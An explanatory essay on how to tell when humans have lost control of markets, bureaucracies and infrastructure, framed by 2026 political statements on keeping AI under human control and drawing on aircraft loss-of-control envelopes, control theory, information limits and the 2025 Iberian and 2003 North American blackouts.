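# How to tell when humans have lost control of a market, a bureaucracy or an infrastructure

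## What it means for anyone to be in control

Inflation, the voltage on a power grid and the decisions of a benefits office all result from large systems of people, rules and machines. A central bank is responsible for steering inflation, a grid operator for steering voltage, and a minister for steering the benefits office's decisions. They have lost control when their steering no longer works. Economists, engineers and political scientists have studied how to recognise this, mostly separately and with different measures.

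Artificial intelligence brought the question of control to heads of government in 2026. On 21 September, 22 presidents, prime ministers and other senior officials signed a statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the office of the President of Finland, 2026). Two days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a United Nations meeting that companies should not build advanced systems without strong evidence that people can align and monitor them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

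Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice that autumn. According to China's readout of their September talks, Xi proposed continuing a dialogue on AI and jointly preventing its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi asked for the technology to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ten days after Bessent's remark, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office,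 *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

None of these statements gives an observer a test for whether humans are in control. Burnham came closest. He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact", whose first guardrail is that AI does what we want and that we can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The guardrail sets no threshold for any of these three conditions. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates AI models, has not yet published the standards that might supply them. The institute also considers that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

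Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. An officer who approves every software recommendation without time to examine it is "involved" in the decision but has only nominal control, meaning formal authority over a decision without the practical ability to change it.

Controlling AI is a recent case of an older problem, that of controlling sociotechnical systems, in which people, rules and machines jointly produce a result. In the mortgage market, households borrow, banks lend within capital rules, and scoring software sorts the applicants. In a benefits agency, a statute defines who qualifies, caseworkers apply it, and a computer program determines which facts they see on screen. In an electricity grid, the machines are the most visible part, but companies trade the power,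 regulators write the codes, and control-room staff respond to the alarms. Unlike the parts of a boiler, the people in these systems have aims of their own and react to whoever tries to steer them.

### Setting goals and getting them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing about losing control to AI never establishes what control is. They found definitions in other fields, but these were too specific to those fields. Soldiers use the word for a commander's authority over subordinate units, and management scholars use it for the process by which managers get staff to carry out a strategy. Control engineers use it for manipulating an input so that an output behaves as desired. A schoolteacher or a governing party can be in control without exactly fitting any of these definitions.

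Their own definition of being in control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. This excludes travelling faster than light, which is not plausibly attainable, and winning the lottery, which is possible but a matter of chance. They add that the goal must not be a foregone conclusion. Humanity does not control the sunrise, for example, even though anyone who made it a goal would succeed every morning. They leave it to the context how attainable and how reliable a goal has to be. An engineer may mean that a machine runs within its specification 95% of the time, while a traveller may mean only that she will arrive barring something extraordinary.

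Being in control has four requirements. One is the ability to set goals and revise them when circumstances change. A committee that can never agree on goals lacks this ability, and so does one that cannot give up a goal it can no longer reach.

A controller needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, in which each round of sensing picks up the effect of the last action. A thermostat with a heater is about the smallest example. To decide well, the controller also needs a model of what it is acting on. Chin and colleagues draw this point from a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, and argue that the model has to include later effects as well as immediate ones, since an action can feed back and strengthen the trend the controller wanted to stop.

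A feedback loop can run perfectly and still be too weak to keep control. Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and organisms), expressed this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety: a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances. Suppose there are twelve possible disturbances and three possible responses, and that any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Then at most three disturbances can end in the same outcome, one for each response, so there will be at least four different outcomes however well the controller chooses. If only one of them is acceptable, the controller will sometimes fail. Variety also covers strength and timing, so a heater that cannot cope with a blizzard lacks it, as does a heating system that reads the temperature once a year.

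The last requirement is that the goals of the parts agree sufficiently with the goals of the whole. A delivery company relies on drivers who have plans of their own. It can ignore a driver's plan to learn the guitar in the evenings, but it needs him to want to finish the route on time, and it encourages this with bonuses and rules. A driver who must follow a prescribed route, however, has fewer ways to respond when a road closes, so enforcing alignment often reduces the variety of responses that the company also needs. Chin and colleagues connect this with what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which more control in one place goes with less in another.

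They also distinguish being in control of a particular goal from being in control generally. A controller is in control of a goal if some means within its reach would give it a high chance of attaining that goal. It is in control generally if, whenever it chooses a goal and the means to pursue it, those means give it a high chance of attaining the goal.

The general notion of control is a poor measure. A central bank that responded to 9% inflation by raising its target to 9%, and then kept inflation there, could still count as being in control, because the definition allows goals to be revised. An institution with modest goals would also score higher than an equally powerful one with ambitious goals. An outside observer therefore has to hold the goal fixed.

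### The control claim

Holding the goal fixed is not quite enough, since the answer also depends on what Chin and colleagues leave to context. A control claim writes all of it down, in six parts. For a central bank it could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Part of the claim | A central bank and inflation |
|---|---|
| Controller | The committee that sets the policy interest rate |
| Outcome | Annual consumer price inflation, as the national statistics office measures it |
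| Tolerated range | 1% to 3% |
| Time horizon | Back inside the range within two years of leaving it |
| Disturbances | Ordinary recessions, and energy prices up to double within a year, but no war on the country's territory |
| Acceptable cost | The committee's actions add at most two percentage points to unemployment |

The claim is true if the committee has a rule for setting the interest rate that stays within the acceptable cost and brings inflation back into the range in time after every disturbance on the list. The rule may use only what the committee can observe. The same rule must cover the whole list. An economist can usually work out, in hindsight, a path of interest rates that would have dealt with a particular shock, but the committee does not know in advance which shock is coming. If "every disturbance" is too strict, the test can require success in nine cases out of ten. The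 list must also include at least one disturbance that would make inflation miss the range or the deadline if the committee did not act, because otherwise the claim could be true even if the committee made no difference.

Loss of control means that a control claim that was once true has become false. People who disagree about whether this has happened often have different claims in mind. If the horizon in the table were shortened to three months, no central bank would ever have been in control of inflation, because interest rates take longer than that to affect prices. If the cost were removed, the claim would be much easier to satisfy, because the committee would be allowed to cause a depression.

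The declarations of 2026 leave most of these six parts unspecified. In Burnham's guardrail, the controller is "we" and the outcome is whatever we want, and he gives no horizon, list of disturbances or cost. Bessent's formula refers to the presence of a person but leaves out the outcome. Chin and colleagues distinguish control of AI systems from control of the things people care about, such as a dependable food supply. They point out that writers often assume that losing the first means losing the second, without showing how. A government could keep an off switch for every AI model in the country and still see its food distribution fail.

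### Four things people mistake for loss of control

A bad outcome is the most common misleading sign of lost control. Inflation of 9% may follow from a shock that the committee was never expected to handle, or from its decision that lowering inflation would do too much harm. Chin and colleagues accept that a controller can have a sound goal and adequate means and still miss the goal. Good outcomes can mislead too. If no serious shock arrives for ten years, a committee whose instruments have stopped working will have the same record as a competent one. Control can even be lost while every reading is still normal. This happens when the system leaves what engineers call the safe set, the conditions from which some available action can still keep it within acceptable bounds.

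Sometimes control only moves from one body to another. When a national central bank joins a currency union, it can no longer set interest rates for its own economy, but the union hasn't lost control because a committee sets rates for all its members. Chin and colleagues think disruption alone is enough for people to lose control, although discussions of AI tend to assume that machines gain what people lose. If parties to lawsuits swamp a court with AI-generated fake evidence, the court loses some control over its own verdicts, even though no machine has gained that control.

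Sometimes people never had the control they are said to have lost. Chin and colleagues cite an argument by Lee (2021) that talk of losing control is misplaced because people never had it. The argument is logically sound, and it means that anyone who alleges a loss also has to show that people were once in control. That can be hard to show, because officials who presided over a calm period usually took credit for it, and their confidence is weak evidence that they caused it.

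Unused control is the hardest kind to recognise, because an instrument that nobody dares to use looks much like a broken one from outside. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a controller has the means to do, from effective variety, which is what the controller will actually do with those means. Their example is a heating system that could warm the room but whose settings never let it run at full power. They count a shortage of effective variety as a loss of control.

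Latent control is the ability to change an outcome, even if it goes unused. A committee that could raise interest rates tomorrow but prefers not to has latent control, as the US Federal Reserve arguably did for much of the 1970s. If the law forbids the increase, or the government would dismiss any member who voted for it, the committee never really had the option and so lacks latent control. Whether an inactive committee is in control therefore depends on why it doesn't act, which an observer can seldom tell from data on the outcome.

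### Whose control, and how much of it

Control always belongs to someone and applies at a particular level. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. Chin and colleagues use this example to show that failures of control at lower levels need not amount to a failure at the top. They examine control separately for individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole. For judging a claim that humans have lost control of a market or a bureaucracy, it helps to use a slightly different division, based on how many possible controllers the claim covers.

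The narrowest claim is that one particular controller has lost control. If a government runs large deficits and makes its central bank finance them with new money, the bank alone may be unable to hold inflation down, even though the bank and the finance ministry together could do it easily.

A broader claim is that no existing institutions can steer the outcome, alone or together. An example might be a panic among lenders that operate in a dozen countries, outside the powers of any regulator. A new law or treaty could still create a body able to deal with it.

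A still broader claim is that no feasible institution could control the system. If a failure spreads across a power grid faster than any sensor and switch can act, neither a new operator nor a better-funded regulator will help unless engineers rebuild the grid. The claim is nearly impossible to establish without limits on the money, time and technology that count as feasible.

A claim that control has been lost may concern one controller, all existing institutions or every feasible institution, and each version needs different evidence. Watching one controller try and fail under conditions it used to manage can be enough to show that it has lost control. Showing that all existing institutions have lost control also requires ruling out coalitions, because a group can sometimes do what none of its members can. The claim about feasible institutions has to rest on an argument about speed, information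 or capacity, because nobody can observe institutions that do not exist. One institution or coalition that can control the system would refute either of the broader claims. Warnings about runaway systems, such as the gradual disempowerment of humanity that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, usually make these broader claims, whereas most case studies concern one controller.

### The objection that nobody steers a society

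Followers of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann would reject any attempt to say when humans are in control of a market or a bureaucracy. He argued that social systems such as law, politics and the economy are autopoietic, meaning they continually reproduce themselves out of their own operations. Courts respond to events in terms of what is legal, while markets respond in terms of payments. Something outside can disturb such a system, but its internal workings determine what happens next.

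Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss at length, argue that outsiders cannot instruct or command a social system, only "perturb" it. They compare political systems to turbulent ecologies, prone to sudden shifts, and describe control as a fantasy that is now collapsing. They recommend "attunement" instead, meaning intervening in ways that the system's own logic can absorb.

Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is very close to control. Someone practising it observes how a system works and shapes its conditions to get a result, much as the delivery company does with its drivers. The two sides describe similar mechanisms but differ over whether to stress the limits of what outsiders can achieve or the capacity they have left. Chin and colleagues argue that if we drop the word "control", we can no longer distinguish an institution that can steer a system towards its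 goals from one that cannot.

The reply refutes the claim that control is impossible in principle. A central bank changes the cost of borrowing, and firms and households respond for their own reasons, without being ordered to. If inflation still falls dependably when the bank raises its rate, the bank is reliably pushing the economy towards a goal, and that is enough to count as control.

But Watson and Brezovec may still be right to doubt that such control is reliable. A social system might reorganise itself so often that the same intervention has a different effect each time, and then no rule would work, however well the controller understood the last occasion. They suspect this of public debate, which now runs through algorithmic amplification and loops of strong emotion. They could be right about that and wrong about mortgage lending. To find out, somebody has to intervene in each system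 more than once and compare the responses.

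## How engineers measure loss of control

Engineers can compare responses to an intervention far more easily than economists can, because they can put the same aircraft into the same stall a hundred times in a simulator, and they mostly agree on the physics. Their measures of control are therefore more exact than those for a market or a bureaucracy, but each requires some knowledge of the system that an observer of a society may not have.

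### Five envelopes for an aircraft

Between 1997 and 2006, 59% of fatal aircraft accidents involved loss of control, yet aviation had no exact definition of it. *Aircraft Accident Prevention*, by Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues, notes that pilots generally report loss of control when the aircraft does not respond as they expect. Pilots with different experience expect different things, so they can describe the same event differently.

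In 2004 the aeronautical engineers Wilborn and Foster proposed a test that uses recorded flight data instead. They started from 24 data sets on loss-of-control incidents. Eleven began with a stall and six with a roll caused by sideslip, in which the aircraft flies partly sideways through the air. The other seven began with other rolls, a pilot's overcorrections, or a swing of the nose to one side.

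From these data they drew five envelopes. An operating envelope is the range of conditions that people regard as acceptable, and each of these is a region on a graph of two variables. Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield, in *Loss of Control in Flight*, describe them as follows:

| Envelope | The two variables | What leaving it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse aerodynamics | Angle at which the air meets the wing; angle of sideslip | A stall, or too much sideways motion |
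| Unusual attitude | Bank angle; pitch angle | A bank of more than 45°, or a nose more than 25° up or 10° down |
| Structural integrity | Airspeed; load on the airframe | Excessive speed or an overloaded structure |
| Dynamic pitch control | Pitch angle projected one second ahead; the pilot's pitch command | A nose that moves against the command |
| Dynamic roll control | Bank angle projected one second ahead; the pilot's roll command | A roll that goes against the command |

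The test is to count how many envelopes the aircraft leaves. Normal manoeuvres, even aggressive ones, usually leave one at most. Two is a borderline case, and three or more count as loss of control. Only the two "dynamic" envelopes compare what the pilot commanded with what the aircraft did. Leaving any of the others shows only that the aircraft is in an unusual state, which an aerobatic pilot might have intended. This limitation hardly matters for airliners, whose pilots do not do aerobatics, but it would matter for an institution that had deliberately chosen an unusual course.

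Wilborn and Foster derived the envelopes and the threshold from the same 24 incidents, so those incidents cannot show how well the test classifies new ones. Kwatny and colleagues value the test for identifying when control was lost, but point out that it cannot explain the loss or show in advance which aircraft are vulnerable to icing or a jammed control surface.

Macedo and colleagues checked the envelope count against the judgement of pilots. They put six experienced pilots, most of them working for the manufacturer Embraer, in a simulator set up as a Boeing 777, and gave them four kinds of trouble:

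- an engine failure
- an elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, with only a quarter of its normal effect
- an engine stuck at half power
- ice on the aircraft

Macedo and colleagues also altered the response of the controls in every case except the engine failure, to imitate a crew that overreacts, reacts late or does both. After each manoeuvre the pilot rated the aircraft on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale, where 10 means control was lost. The team treated 8 and 9 as near loss of control and anything lower as normal.

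Across 108 manoeuvres, the rank correlation between the pilots' ratings and the envelope count was 0.47, where 1 would mean perfect agreement about the order. Macedo and colleagues call this weak to moderate. We can learn little about lost control from this figure, because most of the manoeuvres were normal on both measures. In the most interesting case, a landing approach with ice, pilots consistently gave a rating of 10, but the aircraft typically left two envelopes, which is only borderline.

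Some of the disagreement came from the experiment's design. The pilots had to keep pitch, bank and speed within set tolerances, and anyone who did so would automatically stay inside the attitude envelope. The envelopes also assume an undamaged aircraft.

But the pilots also reported how hard they had to work, which no envelope measures. In the iced aircraft they moved the controls widely and constantly, and some used uneven engine thrust to help with steering. The count hardly changed between scenarios, while the ratings got steadily worse. Macedo and colleagues suggest adding a measure of how fast the pilot moves the controls. For a central bank, a comparable measure might be the size of the interest rate changes it needs to keep inflation in range.

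Bromfield and Landry (2019) found in *Loss of Control In Flight* that most official definitions treat loss of control as unrecoverable, and that most earlier studies had looked only at fatal accidents. They want to include cases in which the crew regained control, because these show what recovery takes. The crew must recognise what is happening, respond correctly, have enough height, and have controls that can still right the aircraft without breaking it. Studying only crashes makes loss of control look harder to reverse than it is, and studying only collapsed banks would create the same bias.

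### The safe set

The envelopes describe where an aircraft is, but whether it can stay there depends on how far its controls can move and how strong its engines are. Kwatny and colleagues look for the safe set, the part of the envelope where some sequence of control movements can still keep the aircraft inside. An aircraft can be inside its envelope but outside the safe set, and then no pilot or computer can stop it from leaving the envelope. Strictly speaking, control is lost at the edge of the safe set, though the aircraft may still be recoverable if some manoeuvre outside the envelope would bring it back.

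Simulations of a NASA scale model of an airliner demonstrated both situations. The envelope set limits on speed and on the angle of climb or descent. In one corner of the envelope, where the aircraft is slow and already descending steeply, the wings cannot produce enough lift. Even with full thrust and the elevator at its limit, the aircraft ends up descending more steeply than the envelope allows.

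In another simulation they stalled the aircraft in a turn and let it spin for ten seconds. They then returned the controls to the settings for a normal turn, and the aircraft recovered after falling about 1,400 feet. After ten seconds of spinning, the pilot could no longer keep the aircraft inside its envelope, but could still bring it back if it was at least 1,400 feet above the ground.

Engineers compute a safe set by finding, for each starting condition, the control movements that maximize the aircraft's smallest margin from the edge of the envelope. If that maximized margin is positive, the starting condition is safe. The calculation needs a model that stays accurate in abnormal flight, and such models were not available for large airliners until NASA and others began to build them.

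A system with a single variable is enough to show how late the readings can be. Let x be the distance of an outcome from its target. The distance grows by 20% in each period if nobody acts, and the controller can add or subtract at most 1 per period:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1

The envelope runs from −8 to 8. At x = 5 the outcome grows by 1 per period, which is the most the controller can remove. The controller can push the outcome back only when it is below 5, so the safe set runs from −5 to 5. The table shows the outcome under full correction from a starting point on each side of the boundary.

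| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 4 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.56 | 3.27 | 2.93 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
| Starting at 6 | 6.00 | 6.20 | 6.44 | 6.73 | 7.07 | 7.49 | 7.99 | 8.58 |

If the outcome starts at 6, the controller cannot keep it inside the envelope, but the outcome doesn't leave until period 7. An observer who only checks whether the outcome is in range will notice seven periods late. An earlier sign is that the outcome keeps moving the wrong way while the instrument is at its limit. This sign appears after one period, but only if the controller is applying its full correction. With half the correction, an outcome starting at 4 would also rise, to 4.3, although the controller could still bring it back.

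The boundary in this example is the controller's limit divided by the growth rate, which is 1/0.2, or 5. If the controller could move the outcome by 2 in each period, the boundary would be at 10 and the whole envelope would be safe. Disturbances shrink the safe set, as does a delay before the correction takes effect. If disturbances can push the outcome by up to 0.4 per period, the controller has only 0.6 left to counter the growth, and the boundary falls from 5 to 3.

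### Controllability

Control theorists have an older and much weaker test, which Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. It shows whether the instruments could steer every variable in the system if there were no limit on the force they could apply.

Suppose a central bank sets one level of monetary stimulus, u, for two regions, and x and y are their inflation rates relative to target. A deviation in the first region fades by 10% per period, and one in the second fades by 50%:

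x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t)

One unit of stimulus immediately raises both inflation rates, x and y, by 1. One period later, 0.9 of the effect on x and 0.5 of the effect on y remain. Kalman's test makes the pairs (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5) the columns of a matrix. Because neither pair is a multiple of the other, the matrix has rank 2, which equals the number of variables, so the system is controllable. The bank can move from any combination of inflation rates to any other in two periods. For example, starting with both rates at zero, a stimulus of 5 followed by −3.5 brings x to 1 and y to −1. A system with n variables passes the test if the effects after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 periods form a matrix of rank n.

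If deviations faded by 10% in both regions, the pairs would be (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9). The rank would be 1, and no policy could affect the difference between the regions.

Passing the test may mean very little in practice, because the test ignores limits on force and cost. Suppose deviations in the second region fade by 11%, so that the regions are almost identical. The rank is still 2, but getting x to 1 and y to −1 now takes a stimulus of 200 followed by −179, which no central bank could deliver. The system in the table above also passes, because with unlimited force its controller could bring it from 6 back to zero in one period with a correction of −7.2.

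The test also shows only whether a controller can bring the system to a point, not whether it can keep it there. In the two-region example, the bank cannot hold x at 1 and y at −1, because that would take steady stimulus in one region and steady restraint in the other.

Engineers can also measure how close the same matrix is to losing rank. Its smallest singular value measures how strongly the instruments act in the direction they affect least. Kwatny and colleagues calculated this value for the NASA model in a gentle climb. The value fell from 0.0019 to 0.0002 and then to zero as the aircraft slowed by about half a foot per second towards its stall. A pass-or-fail test of rank would have passed the aircraft at every speed except the last. They add that a controller designed for one side of the stall point will fail on the other.

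### Counting responses and mapping connections

Ashby's law of requisite variety doesn't require equations of motion. In terms of information, it means the uncertainty left in the outcome is at least the uncertainty of the disturbance minus that of the response. In the earlier example of twelve disturbances and three responses, if all twelve disturbances are equally likely, the minimum is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, the uncertainty of four equally likely outcomes.

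The law suggests a way to check any claim of control. For each disturbance listed in the claim, the observer looks for an available response that would keep the outcome in range. If even one disturbance has no such response, the claim is false.

Counting responses can understate or overstate how much control people have. Ashby's arithmetic assumes that, under any given response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome. A full granary breaks this assumption, because opening it deals equally well with a strike, a flood or a closed port. But a hundred responses are no use in a flood if all of them are for droughts.

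In 2011 the network scientists Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási claimed that you can work out from a map of a network's connections how many nodes somebody has to drive directly to control all of them, and that the strengths of the connections hardly matter.

"Controllability of Complex Networks" (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) presents a way to calculate how many drivers, or outside inputs, are needed to control a whole network. The method selects as many links as possible without letting any two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node where no selected link ends needs its own driver. If A influences B and B influences C, driving A is enough. If A influences both B and C, only one of those links can be selected, so the network needs two drivers. The paper reports that the nodes to drive tend not to be the best-connected ones, and that gene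 regulatory networks need drivers at roughly 80% of their nodes.

If this worked for societies, an observer could map who influences whom in a market and count the drivers. Noah Cowan and colleagues objected in 2012 that the result depends on what happens inside the nodes. Liu and colleagues' count gives a node no dynamics of its own unless the map includes a link from the node to itself. If every node has its own rate of decay, a single input signal is enough to control any network, as long as it can be connected to enough of the nodes. The central bank, for example, needs only one instrument for its two regions, because deviations fade at different speeds in each. Counting from the links alone would give two, because no links connect the regions.

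Other critics pointed to the energy that control requires. Fabio Pasqualetti, Sandro Zampieri and Francesco Bullo showed in 2014 that, for a broad class of networks, this energy grows exponentially with network size if the number of driven nodes stays the same. The stimulus of 200 needed for two nearly identical regions is a small example of the same problem.

If a map of a system's connections shows no chain of influence from any instrument to some part of the system, the controller cannot steer that part. But a map on which everything is connected does not show that anyone is in control.

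### Why societies are harder

The worked example sets the growth rate at 1.2, but nobody knows the growth rate of a real financial panic that precisely. If it were 1.1, the boundary would be at 10 and the whole envelope would be safe. If it were 1.3, the boundary would be at about 3.3. Two economists who agree on every reading but estimate different growth rates could therefore disagree about whether control is already lost at an outcome of 4.

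More data may not be enough to locate the safe set, because an observer needs to know how the system would behave under conditions and corrections that may never have occurred. Some computer models simulate markets as populations of interacting traders. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Social Physics* that many different settings of such a model can reproduce the same market patterns, so a model can fit the past well and still be wrong about the mechanism.

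People also anticipate what the controller will do. Kertész and colleagues note that people change their behaviour when they learn of predictions about themselves. Announcing that an aircraft is close to stalling doesn't make it stall sooner, but depositors who hear that a regulator is running out of options may withdraw their money faster, which raises the growth rate and shrinks the safe set. If depositors trust a guarantee, however, they leave their money where it is, and the regulator may never have to pay out. The safe set of a banking system depends partly on what people believe about the regulator, so publishing an estimate of the safe set can change it.

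Measures that need little modelling are less affected by these problems. For example, it can be informative to track how hard the controller is working and whether the outcome still responds, even if economists disagree about the mechanism.

### How grid operators do it

An electricity grid resembles a society in that companies, regulators and customers all affect it. But as with an aircraft, engineers agree on the physics well enough to specify in advance which conditions put control at risk.

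Fink and Carlsen (1978), in *Power/energy*, defined what operators should aim for in different kinds of emergency. Guzmán, in *Improving Power System Reliability Using Multifunction Protective Relays*, credits them with the five operating states: normal, alert, emergency, in extremis and restorative. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) attaches measurable conditions to a very similar list, with "blackout" in place of "in extremis", the state in which the grid is coming apart. These are the main conditions:

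| State | Conditions in the European rule |
|---|---|
| Normal | Voltage, power flows and frequency are within limits, and would remain so after any failure on the operator's list |
| Alert | Voltage and power flows are within limits, but at least one listed failure would lead to a breach even after remedial action, or reserves have been down by more than 20% for over 30 minutes with no replacement |
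| Emergency | At least one limit is breached, or the operator has activated part of its defence plan, or it has been without essential tools for over 30 minutes |
| Blackout | More than half of demand is lost, or there has been no voltage for at least three minutes |
| Restoration | The operator has started to carry out its restoration plan |

According to IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2021), a severe disturbance can take a grid straight from the alert state to blackout, skipping the states in between.

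In the alert state, customers notice nothing and the readings can all be acceptable, but the grid can no longer withstand every failure on the list. Under the rule, this lost margin is therefore a reason to act before a bad outcome occurs. A long failure of the operator's tools also counts as an emergency, even if the grid is running well.

The list of failures usually follows the N-1 rule, which says that a grid with N major components must survive the loss of any one of them. This keeps the work manageable, because a grid with 1,000 components needs 1,000 checks, whereas checking every pair of losses would take 499,500. Kundur, Paserba and colleagues (2004) say in *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* that this approach has served the industry reasonably well. They criticise it mainly for treating all the failures that limit the grid as equally risky, and they expected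 operators to move towards estimating the likelihood and harm of each failure.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 exposed a further weakness. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the grid satisfied the N-1 rule that morning according to the operators' calculations. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that voltage and frequency had been within acceptable limits until 12:03 and that what followed went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers, though the company had an interest in that conclusion. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, describes a more persistent problem in which voltages in Spain repeatedly exceeded their limits and protective equipment often disconnected generators and customers.

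ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, traces how the collapse spread. Shortly before 12:33, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Twenty seconds later, generators producing more than 1,600 megawatts disconnected within about two seconds. Many of these generators had been helping to keep the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused others to disconnect. An N-1 calculation removes one component from a model of the grid, and its accuracy depends on how well the model represents the way the remaining components will react. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the rules that applied to the generators.

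The permitted voltage range was also too wide. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin below the voltage at which generators disconnect. An operator could be within the permitted range and still close to a cascade. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but staff had to switch them on manually. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

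Automatic defence plans started and disconnected customers, which is the right response when generation falls short of demand, but they could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. In Ashby's terms, the defences had no response to match this disturbance.

Many small solar installations, each below one megawatt, also disconnected during the cascade. Digital Substation notes that the local network companies could not see these installations' output in real time.

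## Whether anyone can see what the system is doing

Operators rarely measure everything that matters, as with the small solar installations on the Iberian grid, so they have to infer the rest from the readings they have. Control engineers call a system observable if someone who knows how it behaves can work out its full condition from a series of readings. Kalman introduced this test alongside the one for controllability, and the mathematics of the two is nearly the same.

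The central bank with two regions shows how observability can fail. Suppose the bank keeps its stimulus unchanged and the statistics office publishes only the average of the two inflation rates, relative to target. The average is 1 if both regions are one point above target, and also if the first is three points above and the second is one point below. The table gives the average one period later.

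| How fast deviations fade in the two regions | Both started 1 point above | Started 3 above and 1 below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 0.700 | 1.100 |
| 10% and 10% | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 10% and 11% | 0.895 | 0.905 |

In the first row, two readings are enough to tell the cases apart. The first region's deviation is 5 times the second reading minus 2.5 times the first. In the second row, the averages always stay identical, so more readings won't help. The third row passes Kalman's test, but the estimate is unreliable in practice. The first region's deviation is now 200 times the second reading minus 178 times the first, so a rounding error of 0.05 in the second reading changes the answer by 10 percentage points.

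Whether this blindness matters depends on what is supposed to be under control. In the second row, the hidden difference between the regions never affects average inflation, so it doesn't matter to a bank responsible only for the average. But if the bank is responsible for inflation in each region, it cannot tell whether it is succeeding.

### What information can buy

Two researchers at MIT, Touchette and Lloyd, proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) that there is a limit to what a controller gains by looking. They measure uncertainty about the system's condition as entropy, in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The limit is

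reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without looking + information gathered

Each bit of information a controller has about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could by acting blind. For example, if a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it, acting blind leaves one bit of uncertainty. A controller who looks first can always turn the switch off. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits, and the switch ends up in the wrong position one time in ten.

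People may still control a system without knowing what it is doing, because some controls need no information. A spring that always pulls a switch to "off" is one example. Institutions have similar controls. A speed limiter on every lorry works without anyone knowing how fast each driver would like to go.

Unstable systems take more information to control. In the earlier example, where the outcome drifts 20% further from its target each period, uncertainty about its position also grows by 20% each period. Corrections move the outcome but don't reduce this uncertainty, so the controller needs at least 0.26 bits of new information per period (the base-2 logarithm of 1.2) to stop the uncertainty from growing. If the distance doubled each period, the controller would need at least one bit.

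For institutions, the theorem is more of an analogy than a measuring tool, because nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate how many bits of information a finance ministry has about its economy. Touchette and Lloyd also point out that low uncertainty is necessary for control but not sufficient. Inflation stuck at exactly 9% is perfectly predictable, for example, but that doesn't mean anyone controls it. Practically every institution has many interacting components and controllers that remember, learn and adapt, and Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves both to future work.

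### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose operators spent most of the afternoon unaware that their alarms had failed. The main source here is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). In the table, AEP is a neighbouring utility, and MISO and PJM are organisations that monitor the grid across several utilities.

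| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generator shuts down in northern Ohio | They know, and ask other plants for help with sagging voltage |
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nothing |
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | AEP phones at 14:32, but the operators have had no alarm and don't pursue it |
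| 14:41 to 14:54 | The server running the alarms fails, then its backup | Nothing; automatic pages reach the computer staff, who don't tell them |
| 15:05 | The first major line hits a tree and fails | Nothing |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and think they have fixed it, but the alarms stay frozen | Nothing |
| 15:32 | A second major line hits a tree and fails | MISO phones at 15:36 about a possible overload |
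| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP fails for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines around Akron are failing | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 15:56 | The main line from eastern Ohio carries more than its emergency limit | PJM phones to warn them, but they still think the trouble is AEP's |
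| 16:06 | That line disconnects and the cascade begins | |

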